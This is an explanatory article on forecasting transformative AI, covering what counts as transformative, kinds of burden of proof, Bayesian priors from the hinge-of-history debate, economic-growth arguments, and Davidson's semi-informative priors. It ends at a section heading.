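# Burden of proof and biological anchors in forecasting transformative AI

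## What is being forecast, and what a burden of proof is

Transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters expect it within years or a few decades. Others expect the world to carry on roughly as it has, and think that anyone who predicts otherwise needs very good reasons.

Two questions underlie the disagreement. The first is whether the burden of proof lies with those who predict an early arrival, those who predict business as usual, or both. The second is whether biology can supply a starting probability. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and researchers have tried to estimate how much computation it performs, but it is disputed whether those estimates help predict when TAI will arrive.

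### What counts as transformative

The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Holden Karnofsky helped to run. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The loose one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one covers any AI that meets at least one of these conditions:

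- It can do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Karnofsky conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other. The loose one concerns a change in the world, while most of the detailed one concerns an ability, which a machine could have for some years before the economy changed. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because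 they had heard so much about a "4th industrial revolution". Anyone who takes TAI to mean something on the scale of electricity will naturally forecast an earlier date for it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can, is a more demanding target than transformative AI. Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced a target between the two, called PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology, though it need not be able to do anything else.

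A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice of what to forecast matters. In 2040, AI systems become good enough at proposing hypotheses and designing experiments to speed up technological progress as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while people still run the laboratories. In 2048, machines take over the laboratories too. In 2060, a system first matches people at every intellectual task, including those unrelated to research. A forecast of 2040 would be right for TAI, eight years early for PASTA and twenty years early for AGI.

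In that history, partial automation was enough to transform the world, but it might not be enough. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky identified the gap between partial and full automation as the weakest point of his own argument. He argued that dramatic acceleration follows if AI automates everything that research needs, but it might not follow if AI automates only 99%.

Published figures also mix the targets. In his 2021 essay on the burden of proof, *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky listed his own probabilities for something like PASTA alongside another report's best guess of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He noted in a footnote that the figure for TAI could be higher, because something like PASTA might come before AGI.

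### Why a timeline is not a date

A timeline in this field is a probability distribution over the year TAI arrives. Forecasters usually give the chance that it will arrive by each of a few years. Karnofsky put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. The remaining third covers later years and the possibility that TAI never arrives.

People tend to quote only the median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%. This leaves out most of the forecast. Two forecasters can share a median of 2060 while one gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving by 2036 and the other gives it 25%. That difference matters more than the shared median to anyone planning for the 2030s.

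The curve is also unlikely to be symmetric around its median. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, the best-known biological forecast, uses a "biological anchors" model to turn estimates of biological computation into dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarises the model's output as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 90% only after 2100. The median is therefore 21 years after the 10% point but more than 48 years before the 90% point. If a forecaster assigns any probability to transformative AI never arriving, the distribution has no mean year.

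A forecaster can also hold a probability more or less firmly. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the chance of TAI within 20 years was at least 10%, and called this view moderately robust. He was highly confident only that a maximally thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

### Units of computation

The biological forecasts use quantities of computation, or "compute". One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total compute a task takes is counted in FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second, which measures how fast a machine works.

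Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to produce a model, as they repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. It doesn't include the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. A cluster of chips sustaining 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to do that much computation. A cluster a tenth as fast would take 290 days, but the training compute would be the same.

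Each step in the exponent is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. Forecasters work in orders of magnitude because their estimates differ so widely. Cotra's central estimates of the compute that training TAI might take range from about 10²⁸ to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, depending on the biological anchor.

Estimates of the brain's computation are usually given as a rate, in FLOP/s, but the cost of training depends on the total number of operations. To convert the rate into a total, a forecaster has to decide how long the brain, or a machine like it, spends learning. That period could be a childhood or the whole of evolution, and much of the difficulty with biological forecasts comes from having to choose it.

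### Three burdens, and the arithmetic of the first

"The burden of proof is on you" can mean several things, and a forecaster may carry one of these burdens without the others. An *evidential burden* is the amount of evidence a claim needs, given how improbable it was to begin with. A *dialectical burden* is a duty to offer the other side an argument in a discussion. A *practical burden* is how sure one has to be before acting.

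The saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is about the evidential burden, and it comes down to arithmetic on odds. The prior is the probability one gives a claim before considering the detailed evidence. To turn a probability into odds, divide the chance that the claim is true by the chance that it is false: 1 in 1,000 becomes odds of 1 to 999. The Bayes factor is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

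posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

A crate holds 1,000 valves, exactly one of them faulty, and an inspector picks one at random. The inspector's test always flags a faulty valve but also flags one in 20 sound valves, so a flag has a Bayes factor of 20. It raises the odds that the valve is faulty from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. Reaching even odds would require a Bayes factor of 999, and reaching 90% confidence would require about 9,000.

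Several modest pieces of evidence can together overcome a low prior, because independent Bayes factors multiply. Positive results from three independent tests, each with a Bayes factor of 20, give a combined factor of 8,000, which raises a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 89%. If the tests share a defect, the second and third results have factors much lower than 20. Similarly, several forecasts that rely on the same assumption provide less evidence than independent forecasts would.

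The prior of 1 in 1,000 came from the crate, which served as the reference class. A reference class is the set of cases to which one compares a new case to get a starting probability. Suppose the inspector now learns that the faulty valve belongs to a particular batch of 50, and that the valve in hand does too. The prior rises to 1 in 50, and a single flag from the same test now raises the probability that the valve is faulty to about 29%.

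Karnofsky thinks that people who react to a claim with "that's too wild" usually have in mind some salient, perhaps oversimplified, way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, when a founder says her startup will be the next Google, the listener thinks of the huge number of startups that were not. There is no agreed reference class for TAI, and counting centuries of human history gives a very different prior from counting years of AI research.

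### Who owes whom an argument

*Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (Dare and Kingsbury, 2008) says that the dialectical burden should mostly add nothing to this arithmetic when an inquiry aims at truth. Courts favour the defendant because they aim to protect rights as well as to find out what happened. Debating societies let a bad argument stand until the other team rebuts it, because they are testing the teams. When people only want to know what is true, both sides need reasons, and neither should win by default.

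Dare and Kingsbury use the stomach ulcer as a cautionary example of a misplaced burden of proof. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report that a bacterium was linked to ulcers, which doctors then blamed on excess acid. The organisers of an Australian gastroenterology meeting rejected Marshall's report, one of eight they turned down out of 67 submissions. A double-blind trial in 1988 supported the bacterial theory, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury argue that newcomers and defenders of the accepted view must meet the same standard, and that newcomers often have more work ahead of them only because the defenders have already done theirs.

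The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford went further and accused scholars of a "hasty transference" of the burden of proof from law to ordinary argument. A court needs a threshold of proof because it has to reach a verdict, but people who only want to adjust their degrees of belief don't. On this view, without a threshold there is no burden to allocate, and people only have to judge how far the evidence should change their beliefs.

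This reduction is attractive for forecasts stated as probabilities. Someone who gives TAI a 1% chance of arriving by 2060 gives a 99% chance that it won't. That is a strong claim too, and it needs support, if only from a well-chosen reference class.

The reduction does not always work, however. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2013), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, separate the duty to *possess* evidence from the duty to *provide* it. When truth is the only aim, the duty to possess evidence applies equally to a claim and its denial, since whatever raises one's credence in the claim lowers one's credence in the denial by the same amount. The duty to provide evidence can still be uneven, because people have limited time. Somebody who claims to have achieved cold fusion should give his evidence first, because nobody can investigate every improbable claim and its improbability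 already counts against it. In such a case the dialectical burden follows from the evidential one. Once he has made a decent case, the duty to provide evidence may pass to the doubters, though the prior probability of his claim does not change.

In other cases, the burden of proof has little to do with the prior. A stranger who says his name is Chris doesn't have to prove it, even though most strangers are not called Chris, because people are reliable about their own names. Tax authorities make taxpayers document their income, whether or not the declared sum is surprising, because taxpayers hold the records. By the same reasoning, a forecaster with an elaborate private model ought to lay out its assumptions even if its conclusion is ordinary.

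### How sure one must be before acting

*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) answers Hahn and Oaksford with an example from the American jurist John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in his property, and B is against it. If M remains in doubt, he keeps his money, so B can win without arguing. A bears this risk of failing to persuade throughout, however often the task of producing the next argument passes between A and B. Walton (1988) had asked how a burden gets set at the start of a dialogue. In this example M's decision sets it, so the comparison with a court works. Hahn and Oaksford's objection still holds where nobody has a decision to make.

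Dare and Kingsbury illustrate a practical burden of proof with a handyman who needs to borrow a ladder to clean gutters. He should not climb it without good reason to think it safe. Aijaz and colleagues explain this by expected utility, since the harm from a fall far outweighs the benefit of clean gutters. He may stay on the ground even if he thinks the ladder is probably safe. The probability required for action therefore depends on the stakes, and can be well above or well below 50%.

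Karnofsky's 2016 judgement is an example of a low threshold. He said that his estimate of at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years was important to giving AI risk as high a priority as Open Philanthropy planned. A reader could accept that estimate, think TAI would probably not arrive within 20 years, and still agree with the funding. The ladder case does not settle which choice is more cautious here, since there are downsides both to preparing for TAI that never comes and to being unprepared if it does.

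## The case that forecasts of early arrival need extraordinary evidence

Many people who hear that TAI may arrive this century feel that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. Karnofsky says this was his own first reaction, and his 2021 essay looks for reasons that could justify it. The main ones are that few centuries can be pivotal, the economy has grown steadily for 200 years, technology spreads slowly, people have overhyped AI before, and no body of experts endorses the claim.

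Karnofsky's claim is about more than when TAI will arrive. He thinks TAI is about two-thirds likely by 2100. If it comes by then, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans as we know them will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever takes over could build a stable galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives about 33% for the loss of human control and 17% for all three, roughly matching the 15 to 30% chance he gives that this is the "most important century".

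### Few centuries can be the most important

Only one of many centuries can be the most important, so the prior probability that it is any given century is low. Karnofsky estimates this prior, although it counts against his own view. Humans have existed for between 50,000 and about 5 million years, depending on who counts as human, which is 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, the prior for any given century is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

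The philosopher William MacAskill built a fuller argument on the same idea in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a unit of resources then rather than investing it. He defines the hinge of history hypothesis as the claim that people alive today are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

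His prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were picked at random from the whole population. Scotland has 5.4 million people, so a Scot should start with a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people there. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, a person's prior chance of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. Raising that chance to 1 in 10 requires a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a Bayes factor of around 3, on reasonable assumptions, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive".

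MacAskill also finds the hypothesis "fishy", which is different from improbable. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely improbable, yet people readily believe the order they deal. If the cards come out in perfect order, though, it is more likely that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, when someone concludes that they live at the hinge of history, MacAskill thinks it is more likely that they have made a mistake in their reasoning. They could make such a mistake because present events are more vivid than past or future ones, or because people who want action on extinction risk have a motive to believe that the risk is high.

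He put a number on this in an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). People at the real hinge would certainly see signs of it, while people at other times would have perhaps a 1% chance of seeing equally convincing signs. He thought this estimate was conservative, given how momentous the Reformation or the world wars must have seemed. The signs then have a Bayes factor of at most 100, which would raise a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

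### How much evidence would be enough

The most extreme of these numbers are unjustified. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, points out that MacAskill's prior assumes an enormous future population, whereas many people who call this century pivotal do so because they fear that population may never exist. Someone unsure how many people will live should average the chance that this century is pivotal over the possible population sizes, and small populations contribute most to that average.

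Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is the last, a person alive now has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on, so the overall chance is at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's figure for a future of a trillion trillion people was 1 in a million trillion, about thirteen orders of magnitude lower. A sceptic would want evidence for the 10%, but even a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would give a prior of about 1 in 77 million.

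Karnofsky himself replies that this is plainly not an average century. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and has already built computers and begun to explore the solar system. He thinks it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within 100,000 years, or to give a 10% chance that it begins within 10,000. Either way, the chance that it begins in any given century is about 1 in 1,000.

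He admits that this still leaves him with a burden of proof. To get from a prior of 1 in 1,000 to his estimate of 15 to 30%, he needs a Bayes factor of about 180 to 430. Three independent pieces of evidence would be enough if each had a factor of six to eight.

MacAskill, on the other side, concedes a figure very close to 1 in 1,000. He accepts that present growth is exceptional and can't last, since at 2% a year for 10,000 years the economy would reach 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. He also says that anyone who sees even a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% chance to its falling within the present 10,000 years. Spreading that 10% evenly over 100 centuries gives each century a 1 in 1,000 chance.

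The figure depends heavily on Karnofsky's window of 100,000 years, which is a guess. A window of a million years would raise the required factor to between about 1,800 and 4,300. If he were sure that the galactic civilisation would begin within 10,000 years, the required factor would be only about 17 to 42. He also can't cite the youth of civilisation and the speed with which it built computers as further evidence for early arrival, because he has already used those facts to raise the prior.

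The philosopher Toby Ord objected in a comment on MacAskill's 2019 post that the prior should not be spread evenly over time. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of one set of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence rules out a later one. Ord started from Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event that has not happened in *n* periods has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of happening in the next. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives 1 in 2,002 for this century. But Ord prefers to count lives, and about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which gives a prior of about 5%, or 2.5% with a variant of the rule that he likes better.

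| Starting point | Prior | Bayes factor needed for 15% | Bayes factor needed for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation lasts billions of years | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million | 4.3 million |
| Low end of Karnofsky's first range | 1 in 100,000 | 18,000 | 43,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 350 | 860 |
| Karnofsky, after his adjustments | 1 in 1,000 | 180 | 430 |
| Ord, counting lives | 1 in 20 | 3.4 | 8.1 |

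MacAskill replied that Ord had changed the subject, because "a lock-in happens this century" is a different claim from "this is the most influential time ever". Laplace's rule gives silly results when applied to superlatives. For example, the first person would have to give herself a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if she knew that billions would follow. His objection seems right, but the arrival of TAI is an event, not a superlative, so Ord's way of setting the prior is better suited to forecasting a timeline.

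The difference between events and superlatives also limits the hinge argument. TAI only has to match the impact of the Industrial Revolution. If the agricultural and industrial revolutions are the only two changes of that size in about 100 centuries, the crude prior for another in a given century is 1 in 50, and raising it to Karnofsky's two-thirds requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 98. A forecaster could even accept a tiny prior for the "most important century" and still think TAI likely, by treating it as one of many great changes to come. MacAskill mainly targets the view, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that the first superintelligent machine would determine the whole future. Forecasters who hold that view do have to overcome the hinge prior.

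MacAskill has a second argument, which doesn't rely on a prior. He argues that an educated European in 1600 would have done more good by passing resources on to us than by spending them, because we know much more. Since knowledge is still growing, he expects later people to be more influential than we are. Mogensen answers that this argument implies our time is more influential than every earlier one, and that self-sampling gives that claim a low prior too.

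MacAskill's own estimate was never astronomically low. In 2019 he put the chance that this is the most influential century at 0.1% to 1%, though he called the range "very made-up and very unstable". He has since told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he has "really changed" his view on AI timelines and takes seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years.

### The economy has grown steadily for two centuries

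The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years. Karnofsky thinks PASTA could push growth to 100% a year or above, which would double the economy every year or faster. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Growth of 100% a year has never happened, and if it were coming soon, one might expect growth to be speeding up already. But when Karnofsky wrote in 2021, growth in the most developed economies was stagnating. He calls this objection reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier.

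His main answer is that two centuries is a short part of economic history, and that growth has mostly accelerated over the longer period. Extending an accelerating trend gives a very different forecast from extending a steady one. Suppose an economy takes 1,000 years to double, then 500, then 250, and so on, halving each time. All the doublings would fit within 2,000 years, so if the trend continued, output would become infinite by a definite date. Physical limits would prevent that, but growth would be explosive before they did.

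David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, extrapolated the long-run trend and projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Roodman warned that his model was too inflexible to fully accommodate an event as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution. This is an awkward weakness, since TAI is by definition at least that large. He wanted people to read the projection loosely, as "merely adding plausibility to an upswing in the next century".

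Researchers also dispute whether the historical data show continuous acceleration or a few separate eras, each with a higher growth rate than the last. If there were separate eras, the data don't show when the next one would begin, or whether there will be one.

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), also for Open Philanthropy, asked how likely growth above 30% a year is by 2100. At that rate the economy would double in less than three years. Davidson concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible. He also gave a reason Roodman's projection could be wrong for decades. People are still an important input to production, and they have had fewer children as they have become richer. This could hold back the acceleration unless robots replace workers.

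That condition makes it hard to use Roodman's dates as evidence for TAI. If growth will accelerate again only once machines can do human work, a forecaster who cites the projected growth to show that such machines are coming is arguing in a circle. The projection is better evidence against the claim that growth of more than a few percent is impossible.

Other economists give reasons to expect growth to slow. MacAskill cites Robert Gordon and Dietrich Vollrath on slowing growth in the leading economies, and Charles Jones on demographic changes that could reduce growth, perhaps below zero, by the end of the century. MacAskill's calculation about atoms shows that even 2% growth must eventually stop, but it could stop gradually. The economic record therefore gives little support for any particular date. Even at face value, Roodman's projection starts in 2043, so it doesn't support forecasts of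 TAI in the 2030s.

### New technology spreads slowly

AI might become very capable and still change the world slowly, because firms, laws and habits take time to adapt. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere thinks AI could reach a level people would call AGI without being very impressive or world-changing. Such AI would have looked like magic to earlier generations, but people would adapt to it, as they did to electricity, the internet and social media.

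Slow adoption mostly delays the effects of AI, rather than the date when AI becomes capable of producing them. If the world took 30 years to absorb PASTA, Karnofsky's 50% chance of PASTA by 2060 could still be right, but the chance of its full effects, and so of TAI on the loose definition, would not reach 50% until 2090.

The opposing view is that advanced AI would speed up the changes that usually take so long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, argues that AI able to accelerate research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Unlike electricity, which could only power a factory, a machine that can do most human work might redesign the factory and retrain its staff. However, it still couldn't make courts or regulators decide faster, or make concrete set faster.

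Whether the history of electricity is a good reference class for AI that supplies skilled labour therefore depends on what causes the delay. It is a poor one if the bottleneck is skilled labour, and a much better one if the bottlenecks are permission, trust and physical construction. Sempere grants that AGI could be as transformative as the Industrial Revolution, but argues that it need not be as transformative as anything could be. A forecaster who claims only TAI can agree.

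### People have overhyped AI before

Some critics complain that enthusiasts have been predicting human-level AI for decades and that today's forecasts are more of the same. Karnofsky answers by citing Luke Muehlhauser's historical review, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, another Open Philanthropy report. Muehlhauser found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people commonly exaggerate how much hype the best-known predictions of that period implied. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term prospect, partly because many had learned from the earlier over-optimism. A second wave of hype in the early 1980s seems to have been more about "expert systems", programs with a narrow commercial purpose, than about human-level AI.

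If Muehlhauser is right, forecasts about human-level AI were excessive during one period, and Karnofsky sees little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on forecasts of early arrival because of that. One failure is a small sample, though it makes up most of the available track record.

Past hype also weakens the case for early TAI less than the complaint suggests. If the valve inspector's test flagged half of the sound valves, a flag would have a Bayes factor of 2 instead of 20. It would be very weak evidence of a fault, but it would not make the valve more likely to be sound than it was before the test. Similarly, if experts would forecast early TAI whether or not it was coming, their forecasts should barely move anyone from the prior, and would not be a reason to go below it.

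A forecaster who wants more weight than this has to show that current methods are better than those of the 1960s. Muehlhauser's review is only partly reassuring. He guesses that he would have found the most substantive early critic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, persuasive at the time, but he isn't confident of it. He also doesn't know whether he would have thought to ask the right sceptical questions himself.

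### No body of experts endorses the claim

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, concedes that no expert consensus supports a 10% chance of TAI by 2036 in the way that broad agreement among climate scientists supports acting against climate change. He says that his claims contradict no expert consensus either, because no field of experts studies the question. It spans AI research, neuroscience, economics and probability theory. He does not want to rely on AI researchers alone, which he compares to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. They have some of the relevant knowledge, but building a technology is a different skill from forecasting its effects.

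Karnofsky offers outside reviews of individual reports in place of an established field's judgment. Machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's biological anchors, economists reviewed Davidson's report on growth, and neuroscientists advised on the estimates of the brain's computation. Nobody had reviewed Muehlhauser's history or separately reviewed Roodman's projection, although Davidson's report covers much of the same analysis as Roodman's. Some reviewers disagreed with significant points. Karnofsky says that none of these disagreements showed a report contradicting a clear consensus, and that the process strengthened his belief in his hypothesis.

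How much surviving the review should count depends on how likely the reviewers were to find a fatal flaw if there was one. If they had a 90% chance of finding it, surviving has a Bayes factor of 10, but if they had a 50% chance, the factor is only 2.

One reason Sempere gives to favour the lower figure is that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments about AGI, while no community has put the same effort into looking for arguments against them. People who find the whole idea absurd usually work on something else. He quotes a fellow forecaster's comparison with Christian apologists, who outnumber full-time anti-apologists and can honestly feel that they have answered every objection. The forecaster notes that this imbalance doesn't show the view is false, since defenders of evolution also had answers ready for creationists.

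Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imprecise concepts. Early writers on AI risk imagined systems quite unlike today's deep learning, and he is unsure which of their worries still apply. He still puts the chance that advanced power-seeking AI will be possible and affordable to build by 2070 at around 40%, and he mainly disagrees with people who are nearly certain of catastrophe.

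Karnofsky thinks it would be a mistake to wait for a mature field, because one could take decades to form and TAI might arrive first. He also expects more people to try to refute the hypothesis if it becomes better known. These are reasons to take the hypothesis seriously now, but they don't make it more probable.

### A rule that fails when it matters most

Karnofsky's last reply is meant to cover most of these grounds at once. Presumably some people, at some time, will live in the most important century. He says we should be suspicious of any way of reasoning that would reliably lead those people to conclude that they don't. He allows an exception for overwhelming evidence, but doesn't think we should assume such evidence will always exist when people need it.

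This is a good objection to absolute rules but a weaker one to a low prior. Someone who refuses to believe anything that sounds wild, or anything without an expert consensus, would miss the pivotal century however strong the ordinary evidence was. But if one century in 1,000 is pivotal, always answering "not this one" is right 999 times. People who only want to be right could accept that record. Karnofsky rejects it because he thinks the one mistake would do far more harm than many false alarms, which is an argument about the practical burden of proof.

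People who weigh evidence by its odds don't need the absolute rule. Karnofsky uses a prior of 1 in 1,000, and MacAskill guesses that ordinary centuries produce convincing signs of a hinge 1% of the time. With those figures, 1,000 centuries would produce about ten false alarms and one true one, so people who saw such signs should put the chance that their century was the hinge at about 9%. They might still have good reason to prepare. To get from 9% to Karnofsky's 15 to 30%, they would need further evidence with a Bayes factor of roughly 2 to 4.

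## Setting a prior from how long and how hard people have tried

The hinge argument counts centuries of human history, and in nearly all of them nobody was trying to build AI. A forecaster can instead count only the years in which people have tried. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Each year she learns how many people work on AI, how much compute they use, and whether anyone has built AGI yet, but nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability she should assign, in 2021, to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

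His best guess was 8%, though he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. He counted software as AGI only if it cost no more than a human doing the same work. Because AGI is harder to reach than TAI, the same method should give TAI a somewhat higher prior.

### The sunrise problem

Laplace's rule of succession, which Ord applied to centuries, began as an answer to a puzzle about the sun. If all you know about the universe is that the sun has risen on each of the *N* days so far, what is the chance that it will rise tomorrow? The fraction of past days with a sunrise is far too confident an estimate, because it gives 100% even after only three days.

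Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely to begin with. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is 80% after three days. This is the fraction of days with a sunrise if you add two extra days to the count, one with a sunrise and one without. Davidson calls these "virtual" observations.

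With AI, what has happened every year so far is failure. After *n* failed years, the next has the 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success that Ord started from. Davidson counted 64 failed years and 16 more years to 2036. The chance that all 16 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/81, or about 20%.

### Why Laplace's rule gives too high a chance

The rule gives success a 50% chance before any trials, so it implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Anyone who knew how long ambitious research projects usually take would have given much lower odds in 1956. The failures since then have lowered the estimate, but it is still too high because its starting point was unreasonably high.

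The rule's result also depends on the length of a trial, and nothing about AI research makes a year the natural unit. The chance of AGI within the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

Davidson's solution is to choose the chance of success on the first trial, *f*, instead of fixing it at 50%. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(*n* + 1/*f*).

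He writes this as 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*), where *N* is 1/*f* and *v* is the number of virtual successes. Laplace's rule and most of Davidson's calculations use one virtual success, which gives the simpler formula. Multiplying the chances of failure as before gives a chance of *k*/(*n* + 1/*f* − 1 + *k*) of at least one success in the next *k* trials.

Davidson's central value for *f* is 1/300 when each trial is a calendar year. In 1956, that value would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 299 years. After 65 failed years, the chance of success in the next 15 is 15/379, about 4%. Laplace's rule gives 15/81, about 18.5%.

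Six more years of failure make little difference to the estimate. With *n* = 71, the chance of AGI over the next 15 years is 15/385, or 3.9%, and under Laplace's rule it is 15/87, or 17.2%. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries would be little surprised that it did not arrive between 2021 and 2026. The chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen much more, to about 2.6%, but only because ten years remain instead of sixteen.

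The unit of time no longer matters if the forecaster chooses *f* to match her estimated chance of success over a longer period. Suppose she thinks a project like this has a 25% chance of success in its first 20 years. Then *f* is 1/61 for yearly trials and 1/721 for monthly ones, and both give an 11.4% chance of success by 2036.

The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failure lowers the estimate. If *f* is 1/100, then after 100 failures the chance of success on the next trial is 1/200 with one virtual success and 1/300 with half of one. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report, linked this number to reference classes. If similar projects have all taken about the same time, a forecaster can be confident in *f* and should use more virtual successes. Davidson preferred between half and one, mainly because he found the resulting updates reasonable.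 With a tenth of a virtual success, 50 failures would cut the chance from 1/100 to 1/600, which he thought was far too much. With ten, 100 failures would cut it only to 1/110, which he thought was far too little. The choice between half and one makes little difference. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of success by 2036 is 4.2% with one virtual success and 3.6% with half of one.

### Which projects resemble building AGI?

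The value of *f* matters more than any other input, and Davidson described all his arguments for choosing it as fairly weak. He used four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his conservative estimate from this class is 1/300, and his optimistic one is 1/50. He considered this class the most relevant.
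- **Transformative technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020.** He guessed that there were about ten and expected fewer than half of one to succeed in a decade, which suggests that *f* is below 1/100.
- **Developments that transformed work and society.** Assuming that there have been two, and allowing for faster technological progress today, *f* should be below 1/130.
- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving an open conjecture in the next year of research. The data are better here than for the other classes, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

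Reviewers proposed other reference classes, such as ancient ambitions like immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. A list of ancient ambitions that nobody has achieved is biased towards failure, just as Davidson's list of successes is biased the other way. Reviewers also proposed using the time from the first idea of a technology to its realisation. The computer took about a century, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, and a median of a century would give an *f* of about 1/100, at the top of Davidson's preferred range of 1/1,000 to 1/100.

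| First-trial probability | Chance within the first 100 years | Chance by 2036, counting from 1956 | Chance by 2036, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Decades of failed attempts are not enough to justify a very low probability of AGI. The table shows that a sceptic using calendar-year trials needs an *f* of about 1/1,500 or less to get below 1% by 2036, which means that in 1956 she would have expected AGI to take more than 1,500 years. Perhaps it will, but she needs an argument for that beyond the six or seven decades of failure.

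A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's Effective Altruism Forum post introducing his work, commented that the same prior should apply to mind reading, highly accurate ten-year forecasts and technology that extends life faster than people age, and that something would be wrong with the prior if it gave each of them a good chance of arriving soon. The second reference class is meant to guard against this. Davidson also answered the general worry that his method makes "crazy" events too likely, saying that *f* should be lower if no serious field has such an event as a central aim. Even with *f* unchanged, the forecast falls if people now put less effort into achieving the event than they once did, or if the event is more likely to be impossible. He admitted that he could not cleanly check the method's predictions for other technologies.

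A high *f* causes another problem once the forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible. If she starts with a 20% chance that it is impossible, 64 years of failure raise that chance to only 23% with an *f* of 1/300, but to 67% with an *f* of 1/10. Davidson thought the second increase implausibly large and took it as a strong reason to keep *f* below 1/20.

### When did people start trying?

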